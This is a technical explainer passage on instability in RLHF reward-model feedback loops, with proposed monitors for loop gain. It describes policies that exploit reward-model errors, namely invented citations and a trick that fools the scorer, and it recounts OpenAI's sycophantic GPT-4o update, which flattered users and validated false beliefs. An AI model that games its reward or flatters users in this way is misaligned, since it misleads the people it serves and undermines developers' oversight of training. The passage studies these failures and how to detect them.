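2. A small change in ψ makes some answers more common and others rarer. The rate at which this shifts the average gradient is the average of ∇ℓ(y; φ*) multiplied by ∇ log π(y). The second factor, called the score function, is positive for answers that become more common as ψ rises and negative for those that become rarer.
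3. The reward model must move to bring the average gradient back to zero. How far it moves depends on the curvature of the average loss, given by its matrix of second derivatives H. A flatter loss requires a larger move.

Together these give

dφ*/dψ = E[I(y) ∇ log π(y)ᵀ], where I(y) = −H⁻¹∇ℓ(y; φ*).

The influence of an answer, I(y), is the rate at which the refitted φ changes as that answer gets extra weight in the data. The reward model's response is therefore the average influence of the policy's answers, with each answer weighted by how quickly it becomes more or less common.

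We can check this with the length example. The fitted line overrates an answer two units longer than the policy's average by 1.5, so giving that answer more weight lowers the slope, and its influence on the slope is −3. Its score function is +2, because raising the policy's average length makes such answers more common. The product is −6. An answer two units shorter than average has an influence of +3 and a score function of −2, which also gives −6. Most answers are closer to the average length, and the product averaged over all answers is −1, which matches the response found earlier by refitting the line directly.

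When the reward model learns from comparisons instead of valuations, the loss gradient for a pair is the error in the predicted preference probability multiplied by the gradient of the difference in scores. Pairs whose preference probability the reward model already predicts correctly therefore have no influence. This agrees with small simulations by Gauthier and colleagues using neural-network reward models, where standard training was most likely to fail when the reward model was too simple to represent the true reward.

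The formula requires the average loss to be strongly convex in φ, as does the convergence theorem. Strong convexity guarantees that there is a single best φ and that H has an inverse. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that large neural reward models don't satisfy this assumption globally. Such a model can have many equally good fits, and which one a refit reaches may depend on the random seed as well as the policy.

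### The term that standard training leaves out

When developers train a policy, they hold the reward model fixed, so the policy's gradient reflects only the current scores and leaves out the effect of the policy's outputs on the next reward model. Gauthier and colleagues describe the loop as a game in which the policy moves first and the reward model responds, and they calculate a gradient that includes this response. It equals the usual gradient plus a "steering" term, the effect of the policy's outputs on its future scores. Retraining a forecast can similarly leave out the effect of a higher forecast on arrears.

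The steering term is equivalent to adding a bonus to each answer's reward. The bonus is the answer's influence on φ multiplied by the average effect of φ on the scores of the policy's answers. It is positive if including the answer in the data would raise the policy's average score.

Suppose people value answers with real citations at 3, answers with invented citations at 0, and answers without citations at 1. The reward model, fit by squared error, scores answers only by whether they contain citations. If half of the cited answers have real citations, every cited answer scores 1.5 and every other answer scores 1. Standard training therefore makes all cited answers more common, including those with invented citations. But each answer with real citations raises the score that cited answers will get after the next refit, and each answer with invented citations lowers it. The bonus for this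 effect is +1.5 for real citations and −1.5 for invented ones, so the total rewards are 3 and 0, which match the values people place on these answers.

Gauthier and colleagues argue that without this term, a policy can fall into "alignment collapse", in which it exploits the reward model's errors and retraining on the resulting data reinforces them. Their remedy, foresighted policy optimization, adds back an approximation of the term. The exact term requires the inverse of H, which takes too much computation for a large model, so they instead use the amount by which training on an answer would change that answer's own score. One version requires the true preferences to calculate this amount. Another estimates the reward model's error from the change between its last two updates, so it requires no extra judgments when selecting answers.

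They tested both on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model with about a billion parameters. In each of 500 iterations, the policy generated eight answers to a prompt. Standard training picked the answer the reward model scored highest, while the new methods added their correction before picking. The policy then trained on the chosen answer. A frozen model of the same size supplied the preferences. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared the answers that the final policies gave to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

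| Comparison with standard training | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction using true preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Correction using successive reward models | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The first result is clear for these questions but hard to interpret, because that version could consult the simulated judge while choosing among the eight answers. Standard training couldn't, so some of the version's advantage may come from the extra information. The second comparison is fairer, but its result is much weaker. Counting each tie as half a win reduces the win rate to 52.5%, and the reported p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.057. The tests also account only for variation among questions, and another training run might give a different result.

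Gauthier and colleagues also kept the experiment small by training only the reward model's final layers, which is closer to the convex case than a full refit would be. The win rates measure whether the correction improved the answers, not dφ*/dψ, so how strongly the reward model responded in this experiment remains unknown.

### Reweighting old comparisons

Ackermann and colleagues propose updating the reward model without any new judgments. Instead of collecting answers from the current policy, they reuse comparisons of the first policy's answers and give more weight to those that the current policy would be more likely to produce. The weight of a comparison is

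[π_new(a) π_new(b)] / [π_old(a) π_old(b)],

where a and b are the two answers. Developers can calculate it from the probabilities that the language models assign to each answer. People's preferences cancel out of the ratio, on the assumption that they would judge a given pair in the same way whichever policy wrote it.

With this weighting, developers could also estimate how the reward model would respond to a new policy before anyone judged that policy's outputs, but the estimate is reliable only for small changes. In the length example, moving the average length by one standard deviation reduces 10,000 old answers to the equivalent of about 3,700, and moving it by two leaves about 180. With pairs of answers, the ratios for the two answers are multiplied, and the 180 falls to about 3. The error bound that Ackermann and colleagues prove has the same weakness because it grows in proportion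 to the largest weight.

In their language-model experiments they therefore raised the weights to the power 0.001, which makes them almost equal. A comparison a million times as likely under the new policy as under the old one gets only 1.014 times the weight. They also measured the KL penalty from the most recent policy instead of the original one. They trained a billion-parameter policy to summarise online posts, using three seeds. An 8-billion-parameter judge preferred its summaries to reference summaries 62.9% of the time after standard training, 71.4% after one reweighted refit and 73.6% after two. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied the preferences and judged the results, the figures were 57.0%, 62.9% and 70.4%.

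The change in the KL penalty accounts for much of the whole method's gains. In a separate comparison with one seed, standard training had a win rate of 59.6%. Changing only the penalty raised this to 67.5%, while the full method reached 68.6% with one refit and 71.7% with two. In the three-seed runs, win rates for these methods had a standard deviation of about 2 to 3 percentage points between seeds, so the difference between 67.5% and 68.6% could easily be chance. The result with two refits is somewhat better evidence that updating the reward model helped, but because the weights were nearly equal, it is uncertain how much of that improvement came from the reweighting.

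## Whether sensitivity could be monitored during RLHF training

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a monitor that tracks the strength of the RLHF loop and warns when it becomes unstable. Gauthier and colleagues come closest. In an appendix, they note that the steering term, which standard training leaves out, is still nonzero when that training converges, and they suggest testing it statistically as data accumulate. They didn't build a monitor. Developers would have to assemble one from methods designed for other purposes, and nobody knows how well the combination would work on a large model.

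### Loop gain

A monitor would track the loop gain, which was −1/λ in the length example. If its absolute value is below 1, small changes in the reward model near a stable point die out. A negative gain makes the reward model swing back and forth, while a positive one pushes it further in the same direction each round. A real reward model can change in many directions, so its loop gain is a matrix, and a monitor can follow only a few of those directions.

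Sensitivity in parameter space is much less useful here. Swapping two hidden units of a neural network, along with their connections, changes its weights but none of its scores. The convergence theorem also assumes a global γ, which neural network losses generally lack.

Comparing scores instead of weights avoids the first problem, and measuring the gain directly removes the need for γ. Developers can keep a fixed set of answers, score them with both reward models, subtract each model's average score for each prompt, and take the root-mean-square difference as the distance. They need to subtract the averages because adding 5 points to the score of every answer to a prompt changes neither the policy nor the predicted preferences.

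*Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) gives some theoretical support for this choice. It defines the sensitivity ε by how the data respond to a model's predictions, and requires the loss to be strongly convex, with constant γ, only in those predictions. Retraining then converges if √(Cε)M/γ is below 1, where M bounds the size of the loss gradient and C bounds how much rarer a deployment can make any region of the data. If the set of possible prediction functions isn't convex, the paper guarantees only that retraining gets close to a stable model. It measures changes in the data with the χ² divergence, and shows that the result fails with the Wasserstein distance.

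Their condition is hard to apply to reward models. The curvature of the usual preference loss is 0.25 when two answers have equal scores but only about 0.018 when the scores differ by 4, so γ can be tiny. For RLHF, their result gives a reason to measure distances between outputs, but not a practical threshold.

Four methods could estimate the loop gain or part of it.

| Method | What it estimates | Extra work each round |
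|---|---|---|
| Compare consecutive rounds | The policy's response | Sampling and scoring answers |
| Train test policies on altered rewards | The policy's response, or the whole loop | Several policy runs, and new judgments for the whole loop |
| Compare successive reward models | The whole loop | Scoring a fixed set of answers |
| Use a covariance formula | The policy's response | Scoring answers from the current policy |

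### Comparing consecutive rounds

The method that requires the least extra work uses the policies and reward models that ordinary training already produces. Developers choose a feature of the outputs, such as average length or how often the policy agrees with the user. They measure how much this feature changed between the last two policies on the same prompts, then divide by the distance between the two reward models. In the length example with λ = 2, the first two reward models have slopes of 2 and 1, and their policies have average lengths of 1 and 0.5. The ratio is 0.5, which is the correct response, 1/λ.

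However, developers often change several things between rounds. If they also lowered λ from 2 to 1.6 for the second policy, its average length would be 0.625 and the ratio would be 0.375. The true response is 0.5 at the old setting and 0.625 at the new one, so the estimate is wrong for both. If training continues from the previous policy, as in one of the options Wolf and colleagues tested, the policy also changes partly because it has trained for longer.

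The method covers only the direction the reward model happened to change, and only the features developers chose. If the policy starts flattering users without changing the length of its answers, monitoring length won't detect it.

### Training test policies on altered rewards

An experiment gives better evidence. It has four steps.

1. Choose a small change h to the reward, such as a bonus for longer answers.
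2. Train one group of policies on the reward plus h and another on the reward minus h, with the same prompts and starting point.
3. Compare the average outputs of the two groups and divide by the distance between the two rewards.
4. To estimate the whole loop gain, have people compare each group's answers, refit a reward model to each set of comparisons, and measure how far apart the two refits are.

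For small changes, the reweighting method of Ackermann and colleagues could replace the new judgments in the fourth step.

This requires many training runs because training is random. Suppose average length varies across policies trained on the same reward with a standard deviation of 0.05, and h changes the slope by 0.1 in each direction. With four runs in each group, the estimated response has a 95% margin of about 0.35. Halving the margin takes four times as many runs.

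Developers could save computation by training each test policy only briefly, but short runs can make an unstable loop look stable. Suppose each training step in the length example with λ = 0.8 moves the policy's average length by 0.01 times the gradient of the penalised reward. The response to a change in slope then grows as follows.

| Training steps | Measured response |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.41 |
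| 100 | 0.69 |
| 200 | 1.00 |
| 500 | 1.23 |

Here the size of the loop gain equals the policy's response. A 50-step test would suggest that small changes die out, although a full run multiplies them by about 1.23. Measuring the response at several run lengths would at least show that it was still growing.

Short runs are especially misleading when the policy's usual answers all get similar scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that the policy's gradient is then small, so training starts slowly even if the eventual change is large.

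It might be possible to calculate the response without extra runs. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) traces the effect of removing one training sample through later rounds of PPO. It separates the sample's direct effect on later updates from its effect on the data that later policies collect. In two-round tests with simulated robots, including the second effect barely changed the rank correlation between predicted and actual retraining results, which went from 0.191 to 0.192 on one task and stayed at 0.218 on the other.

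A similar calculation could track the effects of a small change in the reward, but correlations of about 0.2 are too low for it to serve as an alarm. The result also doesn't imply that feedback in RLHF is weak, because these tests didn't include refitting a reward model to the policy's outputs.

### Comparing successive reward models

Developers can also estimate the whole loop gain from the reward models alone. They score the same answers with the last three reward models, subtract each prompt's average score, and regress the latest change in scores on the change before it. In the length example with λ = 2, the slopes are 2, 1 and 1.5. They change by −1 and then +0.5, so the regression gives the correct loop gain of −0.5.

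Noise alone can produce the same result. Suppose the policy doesn't depend on the reward model, and successive reward models differ only because of independent fitting errors. Across three successive models, the middle one's error enters the two changes with opposite signs, so the regression still gives about −0.5. With enough rounds, developers can avoid this bias by regressing each reward model's scores on the previous model's scores instead of comparing changes. They can also fit two reward models to separate samples of comparisons from the same policy to see how much of a typical change is noise.

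The method can't separate the policy's effect from changes in the raters. If a company hires raters with different tastes, the reward model will change even if the policy stays the same. If developers pool comparisons from all rounds, the estimate describes the training loop with pooling rather than the response to new data alone.

Gauthier and colleagues' correction based on successive reward models relies on a similar comparison. When the reward model takes one training step on an answer, that answer's score falls if it was too high and rises if it was too low. Using these changes to estimate errors on new answers, which the reward model hasn't trained on, loses a lot of information. In a direct comparison of the final policies, the version with access to the true preferences won 446 times, lost 232 and tied 139.

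### Predicting the response from a covariance

The fourth method requires no extra policy training. For each prompt, the policy that maximises the reward r with a KL penalty of weight λ gives answer y with probability

π_r(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/λ) / Z,

where π_ref is the reference model and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The effect of adding a small change h to the reward follows in three steps.

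1. The new optimal policy is the old one with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(h(y)/λ) and then rescaled to add up to 1.
2. The new mean of a feature f is therefore E[f exp(h/λ)] / E[exp(h/λ)], where E is an average over the old policy's answers. Subtracting the old mean E[f] gives an exact formula for the change, Cov(f, exp(h/λ)) / E[exp(h/λ)].
3. If h is small compared with λ, exp(h/λ) is approximately 1 + h/λ. The constant 1 adds nothing to the covariance, and the denominator is close to 1, so

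change in the mean of f ≈ Cov(f, h)/λ.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove the exact and approximate versions for training from a base model, writing β for 1/λ. They apply these results to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief. In their experiments, the difference between the rewards for agreeing with the user and for correcting them predicted whether training would make the model more or less sycophantic.

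Suppose λ = 0.1 and, among the policy's answers to a prompt, the feature has a standard deviation of 1, the reward change has a standard deviation of 0.05, and their correlation is 0.8. The covariance is 1 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04, and dividing by λ gives a predicted shift of 0.4. With 1,000 sampled answers, the 95% margin of error on the predicted shift is about 0.04 if the feature and the reward change are roughly normal.

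Developers should calculate the covariance separately for each prompt and then average the results. If a refit raises every score on medical questions by the same amount, the policy doesn't change. But if medical answers are also longer than average, a covariance calculated over all prompts together would wrongly predict longer answers.

This formula covers only the policy's response. To estimate the rest of the loop, developers could refit the reward model using Ackermann and colleagues' weights, computed from predicted probabilities instead of a trained policy's probabilities.

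The formula fails if the current policy is far from optimal. Shapira and colleagues expect PPO to approximate the optimum only near convergence and with a flexible enough policy. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that common RLHF algorithms optimise approximations of this objective. In the 50-step test above, the formula would predict a response of 1.25, but the policy had moved by only 0.41 per unit. At the λ of 0.0001 that Wolf and colleagues used, a covariance of 0.04 implies a shift of 400 standard deviations, far outside the range where the approximation works.

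Rare answers can cause a large error in the approximate formula, even at the optimum. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a trick that fools the reward model, and an update raises the score of those answers by 1. The reward change has a standard deviation of only 0.03, less than in the example above. With λ = 0.1, the approximate formula predicts that the share of answers with the trick will rise by one percentage point. The exact formula gives a rise from 0.1% to 96%. If developers sampled 100 answers, there would be about a 90% chance that none contained the trick. In that case, both formulas would predict no change.

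### When to raise an alarm

A loop gain of 1 is the natural threshold, but every estimate of the gain has a margin of error. Developers could train test policies each round and base their response on where the interval around the estimate lies relative to 1.

- If the whole interval is below 1, they continue.
- If it contains 1, they collect more data or make a smaller update.
- If the whole interval is above 1, they pause before starting another round.

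Checking every round increases the risk of a false alarm. With a true gain of exactly 1 and a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, ten independent checks have a 40% chance of at least one. A simple correction divides the 5% by the number of planned checks, so each of the ten has a 0.5% chance of a false alarm and uses an interval of 2.58 standard errors on either side. Checking 20 features in each round would mean 200 checks, but the interval would widen only to 3.48 standard errors.

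The correction delays real alarms. Suppose the true gain has a magnitude of 1.25, as in the length example with λ = 0.8, and the refits add no noise.

| Policy runs per round | Estimate needed for an alarm | Chance of an alarm in one round | Chance within three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.46 | 12% | 32% |
| 32 | 1.23 | 60% | 94% |

Over three rounds, the swings in the reward model nearly double. With eight runs per round, developers would probably notice the swings before the alarm went off.

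If the number of rounds isn't fixed in advance, developers need a test that stays valid however long it continues. Gauthier and colleagues suggest adapting what appears to be their own study of monitoring in games, *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026). The study tests whether players are in equilibrium, meaning that no player could gain by changing only their own strategy. The test is a series of bets against equilibrium. The bettor starts with one unit of money and wins whenever a player would have done better with another action. If the players are in equilibrium, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%, so reaching 20 is grounds for an alarm.

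To follow many possible deviations at once, one can multiply the threshold by the number of deviations. A less strict version limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms and detects more real deviations.

For RLHF, the bet could be that the loop gain is above 1. If measured gains always lie between 0 and 2, each round could multiply the money by 1 + s(gain − 1), where s is a stake between 0 and 1. This is safe but slow. Even if every measurement were 1.2 and s were 1, the money would take 17 rounds to reach 20. When the size of the deviation is not known in advance, the paper's general bound on the average delay is about 1,900 measurements for a deviation of 0.2.

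Such a test therefore suits a stream of thousands of user conversations better than a few rounds of RLHF. A long stable period would also reduce the money and so delay detection if the gain rose later.

Testing once per round is closer to the batch method in *Test-then-Punish* (2026), another study of repeated games. In that method, players collect a batch of observations before deciding whether someone has deviated. This lets them test for any deviation, but they can't react until the batch is complete.

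The right response to an alarm depends on the sign of the gain. With a gain of −1.25, developers can average each refitted reward model equally with the previous one, which changes the gain to 0.5 − 0.625 = −0.125, and the swings quickly disappear. With a gain of +1.25, the same averaging gives 0.5 + 0.625 = 1.125, so the reward model still diverges, but more slowly. Raising λ weakens the policy's response in both cases. Collecting more data makes the estimate more precise but doesn't stabilise the loop.

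### A smooth response and a sudden one

This alarm should work reasonably well when the response changes gradually. Suppose developers lower λ in the length example from 2 to 1.25, then to 1 and 0.8, so the size of the gain rises from 0.5 to 0.8, 1 and 1.25. With 32 policy runs per round, they would almost certainly be cleared to continue when the size of the gain is 0.5. When it is 0.8, and the loop is still stable, there is a 62% chance that the interval would contain 1 and prompt a smaller update.

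The same alarm can also fail when the response is sudden. In the earlier example, a trick appears in one answer in 1,000. The gap is the score of answers with the trick minus the score of the others. Suppose the gap starts at 0, and each refit sets it to 0.2 minus the share of the policy's answers that contain the trick. The reward model then slightly overrates the trick when it is rare and penalises it once judges have seen it often. With λ = 0.1, the loop settles with the trick in about 0.7% of answers. With λ = 0.01, the loop behaves as follows.

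| Round | Gap in score | Answers with the trick | Loop gain for a tiny change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1% | −0.1 |
| 1 | 0.2 | nearly 100% | almost 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | almost 0% | almost 0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | nearly 100% | almost 0 |

The policy alternates forever between always using the trick and never using it, yet testing it with a tiny change in reward gives a gain near zero every time. The response is steep only when the gap is around 0.07, and the loop skips that region in both directions. With such a low λ, the policy behaves almost like the unpenalised policies that Xu analyses, which can jump at a tie.

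Comparing successive reward models would detect the problem at round 2, when a change of +0.2 in the gap leads to a change of −1. By then, the policy has produced a full round of bad answers. Developers could detect the problem earlier with a test as large as the planned update, by training a trial policy on the new reward model and checking its outputs before releasing the policy or collecting comparisons.

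### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

An April 2025 update to ChatGPT showed that a company can measure people's response to a policy and still miss a serious problem. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a new version of GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI rolled it out on April 24 and 25. By April 27, the company could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and it changed the model's instructions that night. On April 28, it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

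The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment, and its account includes no experiment that separates the effects of the changes.

The covariance formula shows how a small change in weighting could have a large effect. Suppose 30% of answers agree with a user's false belief. The main reward scores those answers 0.5 lower than the others, and the thumbs signal scores them 0.5 higher. Shifting a tenth of the weight from the main reward to the thumbs signal raises the score of agreeing answers relative to the others by 0.1. With λ = 0.1, agreement rises from 30% to 54% under the exact formula. These numbers are invented, because OpenAI hasn't published the real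 rewards or weights.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran A/B tests with a small number of users, comparing thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The results favored the new model. A randomized test like this can show how users' immediate reactions depend on the model. But thumbs ratings were also part of the reward, so a model that had learned to earn them by flattering people would do well on that measure. OpenAI's launch process included no specific test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway because users' reactions were positive.

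OpenAI said in an earlier statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how users' interactions change over time. A short A/B test has the same limitation, because if flattery gradually changed who used ChatGPT or what they rewarded, the effect would appear only in later feedback.

Monitoring loop gain might not have helped either, because the failure followed a single update and OpenAI's account contains no evidence that repeated refits were diverging. It would have been more useful to measure how strongly the new reward affected agreement with false beliefs, but someone would first have had to choose that feature.

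### Convergence to a bad reward model

A loop can converge to a reward model that encourages bad behavior. In the length example, suppose raters favor long answers, adding one point for each extra unit of length. Refitting then turns φ into 3 − φ/λ instead of 2 − φ/λ. With λ = 2, the reward model settles at a slope of 2 instead of 1.33, and the policy's increase in answer length over the reference model is 50% larger. The loop gain is still −0.5, because a constant bias moves the stable point without changing how strongly the loop responds. Even a precise estimate of sensitivity or loop gain would therefore not reveal the bias.

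The steering term that Gauthier and colleagues propose to test could reveal some failures of this kind. It can remain nonzero at convergence when the reward model is too simple to represent people's preferences. But if raters consistently prefer flattery and the reward model predicts their choices perfectly, refitting it on any answer leaves it unchanged, so the steering term is zero even though the language model has learned to flatter.

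Finding that bias requires evidence from outside the loop, such as questions with known answers or careful review by people who don't supply the training feedback. Once developers can identify agreement with false beliefs, they can correct for it. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change to the reward that stops training from making the model more sycophantic. The change is a penalty for agreement.
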